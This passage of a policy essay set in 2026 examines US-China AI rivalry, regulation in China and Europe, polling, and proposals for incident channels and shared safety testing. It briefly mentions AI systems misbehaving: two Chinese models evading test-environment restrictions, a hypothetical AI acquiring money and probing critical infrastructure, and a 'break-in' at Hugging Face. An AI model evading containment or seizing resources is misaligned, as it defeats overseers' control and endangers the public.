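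That conclusion is modest and hard to dispute, but Chinese developers might still have caught up sooner without the rules. Sheehan himself attributes much of their success to talent and engineering. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba can afford to build at scale. Those strengths could have outweighed a real slowdown from regulation.

The rules also applied mostly to services and left research alone. If filing always takes three months, each chatbot reaches the Chinese public three months late, but the company can train its next model while it waits, so the delay doesn't grow. A rule that required permission before training would slow a company more. A company that builds a model every nine months would complete four in three years, but only three if permission added three months to each cycle. China's experience is poor evidence about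 the effects of such a rule.

Chinese developers also had the advantage of following, because a follower can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. In 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI built its first model on the architecture of Meta's open-weight Llama, and Chinese laboratories have since learned from one another's open releases. Americans want to know whether the leader could accept heavy rules and stay ahead, and a follower's success under the same rules is only weak evidence about that.

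A comparison of the best models misses some of the harm from regulation because it leaves out the chatbots that companies never built when they switched to industrial AI instead of filing with regulators, though some of those chatbots would have failed anyway.

By late 2026 it was also too generous to say that China had "caught up", because its models were still about half a year behind. Sheehan acknowledges that American companies have regained some of their advantage since 2025, thanks to more capital and computing power. China was meanwhile adding rules on labelling, ethics reviews and AI companions. The American recovery doesn't prove that rules hurt, just as the narrowing gap doesn't prove that they are harmless.

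### Why Europe has no Google

According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025), Vice President JD Vance told the European Union in February 2025 that it was "late to the race" because its rules had held back technology. Europe certainly lags, with its companies accounting for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, compared with 73% for American companies.

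Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, denies that digital regulation is the main reason Europe lags behind the United States in technology. Her best evidence is that the EU regulated the digital economy lightly before 2010, yet Europe produced nothing comparable to Google (founded in 1998) or Facebook (2004) in those years. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, for example, protected platforms from liability much as American law did. American companies have also kept innovating while EU regulators fined them.

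Bradford blames four other things:

- **A divided market.** The EU has 24 official languages and many differences between national laws. In a 2019 survey, over 60% of European businesses called value-added tax procedures a significant obstacle.
- **Capital.** Growing companies find it harder to raise large sums in Europe.
- **Bankruptcy law.** European law punishes failed entrepreneurs more harshly, which discourages risk.
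- **Immigration.** Europe does less to attract foreign engineers.

The best reply is that strict rules can keep a region behind even if they didn't cause it to fall behind. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in 2015 that weak privacy law and protection from liability helped Silicon Valley grow. Bradford concedes that the GDPR had drawbacks. Many apps left Google's app store after it took effect, and AI start-ups found data more expensive to collect. Large American companies had spent an average of about $16 million on compliance by May 2018. Google can easily afford that, so its success under European law is little evidence of how a start-up with ten employees would fare.

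Three of Bradford's four causes are also partly legal, so an opponent could accept all four and still conclude that Europe has too many rules, though mainly non-digital ones.

Bradford adds that rules sometimes make companies more inventive, an idea she takes from the business scholar Michael Porter. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply, while Meta's shares fell 26% in February 2022 after it disclosed what the change would cost. But some of Apple's gain came at Meta's expense, and Apple had both legal and commercial reasons for the change. The example shows that companies can profit from offering privacy, but not that the economic benefits of regulation cover its costs.

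Bradford argues persuasively that digital rules aren't the main reason Europe fell behind, but her case that they did little harm is weaker. In 2024 she thought it was too early to judge the effect of AI rules in particular. The AI Act's duties on model developers took effect only in August 2025, when Europe was already well behind, so they can't have caused the original gap, although investors may have anticipated them.

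### Why four cases can't measure the effect

Ranked by the best model that a locally owned developer has built, the United States comes first, China second, the EU third because of Mistral, and Britain fourth. If we call the rules in China and the EU strict and those in the United States and Britain light, both groups have an average rank of 2.5, so regulation appears to make no difference.

Counting Google DeepMind as British, since its headquarters are in London, moves Britain up to second place. The average rank becomes 1.5 for places with light rules and 3.5 for places with strict ones, so regulation appears very harmful, even though no rules or models have changed. Even this perfect pattern would be weak evidence, because there are six ways to choose two places out of four, and chance alone would put both lightly regulated places at the top one time in six.

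Adjusting for other causes makes the effect of regulation even harder to estimate. A researcher separating the effects of regulation, talent, capital and computing power would have as many causes as cases. Many combinations of effects would fit the data exactly, including some in which regulation helps and some in which it hurts.

Comparing launch dates within companies would be more informative. Filing covers only chatbots offered to the public in China, so the gap between a Chinese chatbot's launches there and abroad, across a few dozen models, would give a rough measure of the delay. It wouldn't show whether the delay affected the company's next model.

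### Who changed the American order

A government that loosens a rule may be worried about a foreign rival, responding to lobbyists, or finding that the rule costs too much. These motives often occur together, so explaining a decision requires looking at its details.

Trump was due to sign his order on testing frontier models on 21 May 2026, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, rang the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". An insider gave Axios a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive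 order*, 2026).

The terms in dispute are consistent with fear of China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, which is about 43% of a seven-month lead. The signed order cut this to 30 days, or about 14%. But a voluntary window doesn't delay a company that declines to take part. The case that it would do harm depended on Sacks's prediction that voluntary testing would turn into licensing (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiences in June gave his prediction some support.

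Lobbying explains the timing better than rivalry with China does. Trump took several phone calls between the invitations on Wednesday and the cancellation on Thursday, but nothing about China changed in that time. According to Semafor, the callers succeeded because they could appeal to allies on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the draft, though, so the industry as a whole did not kill it. The order covered only the models most capable of hacking, so at first it would probably have burdened those two companies more than Musk's or Zuckerberg's. Anthropic may have wanted a more predictable procedure, since the White House had already stopped it from giving more companies access to Mythos.

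Practical objections played a part too. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, CAISI might have had all six to test at once. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also fighting over who would do the testing.

Twelve days later Trump signed almost the same text. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) identifies the shorter window as a change from the draft. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". The signed text calls for "global AI dominance" but never mentions China.

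Whether rivalry weakened American policy here depends on what the order is compared with. The order is weaker than the draft by 60 days, but in March there was no such scheme. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats it as a sharp turn towards oversight. Most likely, the phone calls stopped the signing, and rivalry with China gave a president who disliked regulation a respectable reason to hesitate.

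September was a better test of whether rivalry weakens rules, because Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk called on the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump refused and said that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Google's leadership also supported a coordinated slowdown and that Trump saw the matter as a contest with China. Company lobbying can't easily explain why he refused what those companies' leaders asked for, but either rivalry with China or his dislike of regulation can.

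Companies still had influence. Zuckerberg reportedly pitched that month's White House accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

### Europe's delay and China's softer rule

The EU's 2026 amendment to its AI Act, which member states gave final approval in late June, postponed the duties on high-risk uses. These duties now start in December 2027 for software such as hiring tools and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*. Politicians defended the change as protecting Europe's competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, writes that this defence echoes Mario Draghi's report on the European economy. But she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real"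 and thinks the EU mainly gained time.

The EU kept its duties on frontier models on schedule but gave businesses that use AI, such as banks, more time to comply. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Fear of losing the frontier race doesn't explain these choices well, because we would expect it to have led the EU to relax the frontier duties. The American pressure on allies to deregulate that Abiri describes doesn't explain them well either, because most of the developers still under those duties are American.

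Cost is a better explanation. 송 gives an estimate of €29,300 a year for keeping one high-risk system compliant, so a bank with 20 such systems would pay nearly €600,000 a year. The €5 billion saving that the Commission advertised covers more than the AI Act. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, lists privacy, cookie and data-sharing rules in the same package. European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply.

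Business lobbyists got less than they wanted. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry called the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. The law that granted the delay also banned apps that make fake intimate images (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Legislators surely had economic rivalry in mind, since "competitiveness" implies competitors. But they worried mostly about the cost of doing business in Europe, and only loosely about who builds the best model.

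Of the three cases, China's loosening of its rules in 2023 is the strongest evidence that rivalry weakens regulation, though different clauses probably changed for different reasons. Officials would have had to soften the demand for accurate training data even without an American competitor, because developers could not meet it. The exemption for research fits rivalry better because it did the most to help developers catch up, but companies and scholars had also asked for changes, and the weak economy was another reason to make them. Officials still kept the filing requirement and the political tests, so fear of the United States had only a limited effect.

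### Rules that tightened anyway

Governments have also adopted new rules during the supposed race. China adopted rules on labelling and AI companions, Europe banned fake intimate images, and California and New York passed laws on frontier models. The US Senate's near-unanimous vote against a moratorium on state AI laws is especially significant because, as Abiri notes, the moratorium's supporters had warned that America would lose the race to China without it.

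Most of these rules, such as those on labelling and safety plans, hardly delay a frontier developer. The record therefore better supports a narrower claim about governments, that rivalry leads them to weaken rules that would delay the best models, but few others.

The White House took Anthropic's models offline and slowed the release of GPT-5.6, both on security grounds, even while insisting that the United States had to beat China. This suggests that a government will accept delay when it sees a model as a danger to national security.

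Rivalry may also matter more than a count of new rules suggests, because nobody can count the bills that were never drafted. A member of Congress who expects to hear about China at every hearing may never draft one.

### What Americans would give up for a lead

Politicians who cite competition with China often assume that voters want to win the AI race. Surveys partly support them, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. RAND, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and Pew Research Center, in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), asked how much leading matters. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a poll in which Change Research asked voters to choose between leading and stricter rules.

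| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest")? | 37% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
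| Change Research, in Swartz | 2,299 registered voters, 23–28 March 2025 | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive? | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority preferred stricter rules |

Americans did not necessarily lose interest in the year between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43%. RAND counted even answers just above the middle of its scale, and its figure falls to about 57% if we count only answers of 8 or more. RAND called its result "a resounding yes" to the idea that America must win, but neither RAND nor Pew asked what people would sacrifice to win.

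Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, 12% think the United States is, and 33% aren't sure. The tests suggest that the United States is ahead. Since few Americans believe this, public opinion probably isn't what makes politicians so protective of the lead.

When Change Research asked about regulating AI even if it meant sacrificing America's lead, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In the March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep that lead and slow China down, though they choose regulation over the lead if they can't have both.

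But a forced choice can create a majority that doesn't exist. Suppose 40% of voters firmly prefer rules, 30% firmly prefer the lead, and 30% have no opinion. If two-thirds of those with no opinion pick rules because "stricter" sounds safer, the poll will show 60% for rules. The question also presents the trade-off as real, which Sheehan and Bradford dispute, and it doesn't specify the rules or the length of the delay. "Might lose its lead" is also a mild description of the downside. Asking about keeping the lead "even if more Americans are harmed by AI" would tilt the answers towards rules, while mentioning Chinese military AI would tilt them towards keeping the lead.

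Groups with an interest in the answer have commissioned similar polls. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents creative workers, found guardrails more popular than staying ahead of China. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security, though few people would defend a model described that way.

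An experiment could avoid some of these problems by giving people different versions of the same question. Yujin Zhang and Gary Ziwen Zu plan to do this in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, with 2,200 people each in the United States and China. Each participant will read about a technology, such as an AI system, and say whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The researchers will vary how advanced the technology is and what kind of country owns it.

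So far they have reported only a pilot with 199 Americans. Support for encouraging an advanced technology averaged 3.5 if it was domestic and 2.6 if a competitor country owned it, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Rivalry may therefore make people want more regulation, at least of the rival's products. They don't ask participants whether the government should regulate domestic developers, so the experiment can't test the trade-off that politicians describe. The Chinese half would still be valuable, since all the other surveys here covered only Americans.

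## Whether rival governments can regulate frontier AI together

Politicians would have less reason to fear falling behind if the United States and China adopted the same rules at the same time. Rivals have done this with other dangerous technologies. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. No world government existed to enforce that agreement, so political scientists have tried to explain why rivals keep such promises.

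### What makes an agreement last

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, both from 1984, gave the now standard answer that rivals can cooperate if they share an interest, can tell whether the other side is complying, and expect the agreement to continue. A state that cheats gains something now but loses the agreement's benefits once the other side notices.

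Suppose an agreement to slow down gives each country 2 more points a year than racing would. A country that cheats gets 3 points a year until the other finds out, and then both race and get 0. Leaders may also abandon the agreement for their own reasons, so let *q* be the chance that it survives from one year to the next. If inspectors need *k* years to discover cheating, the agreement has a *q*ᵏ chance of lasting that long. On average, the cheat benefits for a fraction 1 − *q*ᵏ of the agreement's expected life. Complying is therefore better if 2 is greater than 3 × (1 − *q*ᵏ), which means *q*ᵏ must be greater than one-third.

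The table shows how quickly inspectors must catch a cheat for complying to remain the better choice.

| Chance that the agreement survives each year | If cheating is worth 3 points a year | If cheating is worth 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 10 years | About 2 years |
| 70% | About 3 years | 7 to 8 months |
| 50% | About 19 months | About 4 months |

These numbers are invented, but they show that good inspections can partly make up for unreliable politics. They also show why AI is a hard case, since a secret AI system might bring a large military advantage and inspectors might have to find it during the few months it takes to train. If a single system could win the race permanently, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the threat of punishment afterwards would deter nobody.

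James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in 1998 that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, because those terms will bind them for longer. China might accept a one-year pause that left it seven months behind, but it would probably refuse a permanent treaty that did the same.

The Chinese and American governments share some interests. Neither wants criminals to have a model that can shut down a power grid, and Chinese official documents warn about losing control of AI, as American scientists do. But each would also like the other to develop AI more slowly than itself, so they are more likely to agree about particular dangers than about the overall pace of development.

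Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compliance is easier to check for AI than one might expect. Frontier training requires large data centres and chips that only a few companies supply, which also makes export controls possible. Inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with an unreported training run might not answer in time. However, Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power. Checking would be much harder if developers found ways to train dangerous models on fewer chips, or on chips scattered across many sites.

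### Whose promises are less reliable?

American presidents often abandon international commitments made by their predecessors. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. A treaty is harder to make, because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but a president can leave one almost as easily. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with six months' notice. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese contacts in Shanghai were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

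Xi Jinping has no term limit and faces no competitive election, so he could keep a promise for many years. But no court, legislature or opposition party can hold him to it. In 2017 China's foreign ministry dismissed the 1984 declaration on Hong Kong, which Britain considers a binding treaty, as a historical document without practical significance. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw Chinese attacks on American firms fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

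The two countries are therefore unreliable in different ways. An American withdrawal is usually public, and everyone knows when the next election is. The Chinese government could stop complying quietly, with no free press to report it. In the calculation above, American politics lowers *q* and Chinese secrecy raises *k*. A lasting agreement would need bipartisan support in the United States and unusually good access to Chinese data centres.

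### Certification, a nuclear-style agency, or many bodies

Robert Trager and several co-authors proposed "jurisdictional certification" in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would check whether each country's government oversees AI properly, without inspecting companies itself. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

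Aviation works somewhat like this. In 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's aviation authority no longer met international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until the authority regained its rating in 2023. This approach is attractive for AI because governments would keep their own regulators and foreign inspectors would see few company secrets.

The threat of exclusion is the weak point, because Chinese AI developers sell little in the United States, whereas Mexican airlines need American airports. A ban on all goods made with AI would hurt China far more. But factories increasingly use AI at some stage of production, so the ban could cover most of China's exports, and few governments would start a trade war of that size over a failed audit. China could also set up a rival club whose certificates are easier to get. Auditors would face the same problem as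 researchers who measure state capacity, since a government can publish excellent rules and ignore them.

Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The new agency would promote AI research, share the benefits and monitor safeguards, and it could grow out of existing cooperation between AI safety institutes. A second agreement, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their AI regulation.

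An agency could detect violations that governments hide from one another, and access to chips would reward countries for joining. Belfield himself expects that building the agency could take decades. The nuclear comparison is also weakest for the countries that matter most. The IAEA mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they offer. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals through treaties with each other.

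Chips may also become less attractive to China as a reward. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Several of Graylin's contacts brought up an IAEA-style body without prompting, but they wanted an international standard for safety tests, perhaps linked to the United Nations. Such a standard would be a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

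A "regime complex" is a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Keohane and David Victor used the idea in 2011 to describe climate policy, and Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick applied it to AI in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. One body might assess the science, another write technical standards, and a small group of countries test models together. Governments can start wherever they agree, and a quarrel in one body need not stop work in the others. But they can also take each issue to the body with the weakest rules, and poor countries can't afford to send experts to every meeting. Worse, all the bodies may avoid the hardest problem. AI already has something like a regime complex, so we can judge its record so far.

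### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. But China did not join the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that China signed.

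American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to discuss export controls. The talks achieved little, but that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

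Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December.

| Meeting | What they agreed on AI | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To set up a dialogue between the governments | What it would cover |
| Washington, September | To hold the next round by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents | Who would staff the channel, and what counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | That humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Which decisions, and how anyone could check |

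The US, through Bessent, proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) explains that the channel was meant for incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the agreement from the Chinese side.

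The White House version used the term "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake (IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. By November Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

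The military agreement is hard to interpret. In one interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A ship's defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither government could easily inspect the other's weapons to check whether they complied.

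On the same trip, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met, and analysts expected this to strain the truce, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

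The two governments reached agreements at the 2026 meetings even while one was cutting off the other's supply of chips, which is evidence against the view that rivalry makes cooperation impossible. But none of the agreements requires a developer to delay a model. The governments have avoided the hardest problem in the theory, which is getting rivals to promise to give something up.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations

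China has meanwhile founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the reported founders. No major Western democracy joined. Singapore was considering an invitation in September, according to The Straits Times.

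WAICO mostly offers help with using AI. Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, along with cooperation centres for South-East Asia and Africa. One interpretation is that China wants to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN can agree on anything binding. Another is that WAICO does much the same work as a fund the UN has proposed and could complement it. Graylin thinks the first interpretation is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO does. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status in WAICO instead of boycotting it.

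The UN has two new bodies for AI. One is an independent scientific panel that assesses the evidence, as the climate panel does for global warming. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. In November, according to Xinhua's review of the month, the panel advised countries that they could benefit from AI without building frontier models, for instance by adapting open-weight ones. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July. Most of the non-governmental groups that submitted comments put safety first, while governments gave priority to acquiring skills and computing power.

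Those priorities help explain why so little international work concerns frontier models. Most governments will never supervise a frontier developer, so they would rather discuss how to get AI than how to restrain it. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, tried to combine the two concerns at a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown. He warned that countries differ enormously in their ability to handle AI risks, and called for an international framework to manage those risks, with trusted and independent oversight. The framework would still need support from the United States, which voted against even a panel of scientists.

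### The contest over technical standards

Technical standards get less attention than summits but can have more practical effect. International standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules require members to base many of their technical regulations on relevant ones, so a committee's definition of a "safe" AI system may become law in dozens of countries. The company or country that writes the first draft often has an advantage because its products already comply. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were drafting facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many African governments adopt.

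China's market regulator, which has led work on dozens of AI standards, announced in November that China and several other countries had drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI. Xinhua called it the world's first proposed international standard on governing generative AI. The guideline covers common problems such as deepfakes and "poisoned" models, which an attacker has corrupted by tampering with the training data. Agreement on these problems is useful, but it would not establish a common test for whether a model can design a virus.

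The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including those that write standards. The contest over standards is therefore political as well as technical, though American and Chinese engineers still sit on many of the same committees. A shared method for measuring how well a model can hack would help both governments, whichever proposed it.

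### Agreements that need no trust

Matt Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would make its own AI safer to protect its own citizens, whatever the other did. The two governments would meet to exchange safety methods and to learn how seriously the other takes each risk.

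If Chinese officials explained how they test for dangerous biological knowledge, the Americans could try the method themselves without having to believe anything else the Chinese said. Sheehan would share a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. Singer also favours talks on testing, but would exclude specialist knowledge in fields such as biology and the prompts that extract sensitive information from models. Singer thinks the chances of cooperation are better than in 2024, partly because the Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results resembled his company's.

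Such talks could also correct false beliefs. A government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will probably assume there are none and cut its own. Sheehan argues that detailed conversations usually reveal whether people have thought about a problem, though officials can learn to sound well informed. The bigger limitation is that safety in parallel works only for precautions a country would take anyway. It gives neither government a reason to accept a six-month delay that makes sense only if the other accepts one too. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough.

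An incident channel needs slightly more trust. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations written before the September agreement, argues that existing hotlines lack speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. Lawfare gives an example in which an American drone malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US military might want to tell China quickly that the behaviour is unintended. Or an AI system in a third country might start accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, leaving the two governments only minutes to respond.

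China might not believe the message about the drone, because a government that had attacked deliberately could also blame a malfunction. Expert staff and an agreed format for reports would help the recipient check such a claim. Somebody also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified for an alert.

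Rivals who do not trust each other have agreed on rules before. By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were manoeuvring so close together that some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how captains should signal and what they should avoid, such as simulating attacks on the other side's ships. It did not limit the size of either navy, both sides benefited from avoiding accidents, and a captain could see at once if the other ship broke the rules. Participants at the Shanghai conference suggested a similar approach to AI, with tests that both countries recognise and a common vocabulary for incidents. In work whose contributors include Chinese companies and foreign researchers, Qiao and colleagues also call for comparable safety tests and joint incident reporting. They found that cross-border exchange of risk information was one of the clearest gaps.

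| Agreement | What one side has to trust | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Almost nothing, because it can try the methods itself | The United States expects it |
| Reporting incidents | That warnings are usually honest | Agreed, with few public details |
| Human involvement in military decisions | That the other's weapons really work this way | Agreed, according to Bessent |
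| Slowing development together | That the other has no secret project, unless inspectors can check | Neither government supports it |

Some Chinese officials and companies would prefer a larger bargain, in which the United States relaxed its chip controls and China did more on safety. Negotiators often reach agreements by trading concessions on different issues, and Chinese developers told Graylin that a shortage of computing power leaves them less for safety tests. Sheehan and Singer both reject this trade of "chips for safety". Sheehan argues that nobody makes difficult technical progress as a half-hearted concession. The United States also can't take back chips it has delivered if the safety work turns out to be poor. Graylin suggests removing a few less sensitive Chinese companies from American blacklists as a trial, which Washington could reverse.

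### How China answered the calls for a slowdown

Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down, or "pace the frontier", in an essay on 12 September 2026. He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

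China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) dispute many foreigners' conclusion that China had rejected cooperation on safety. They point out that officials mostly attacked what Amodei had written about China and hardly discussed pacing itself. During June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had also said that safety might require a slower pace. Some Chinese media covered those statements, but the government did not respond. This may be partly because Amodei's essay was more prominent,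 but the more obvious reason is that it proposed holding China back.

Outside the Chinese government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Some Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible, as American sceptics did. A few influential people in Chinese AI policy privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing. Chinese experts who talk to American researchers may be unusually open to cooperation, so we can't infer the leadership's views from these conversations.

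In July, Xi publicly called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" with systems for early warning and emergency response. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this call in a memo from MIRI, an American group that wants an international halt to frontier development. Xi's proposal is compatible with an incident channel, but it doesn't promise a slowdown.

A slowdown would be hard to arrange even within the United States. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht explains that companies would first have to agree on what "paced" development means, and then on how to check it. Amodei suggested independent evaluators who work inside companies and can see unreleased models and internal messages. The government would also have to keep competition law from blocking the agreement, and write the agreement into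 law so that every company had to follow it. Trump has shown no interest in doing so.

China has not proposed evaluators inside companies. Neither country seems likely to let the other's evaluators read its companies' messages, so an international slowdown would need tools that show how much a company is training without revealing its secrets. Singer describes the science behind such tools as being at an early stage.

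Singer nonetheless thinks China's position may change as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and MiniMax's M4 have already shown some signs by evading the restrictions on test environments.
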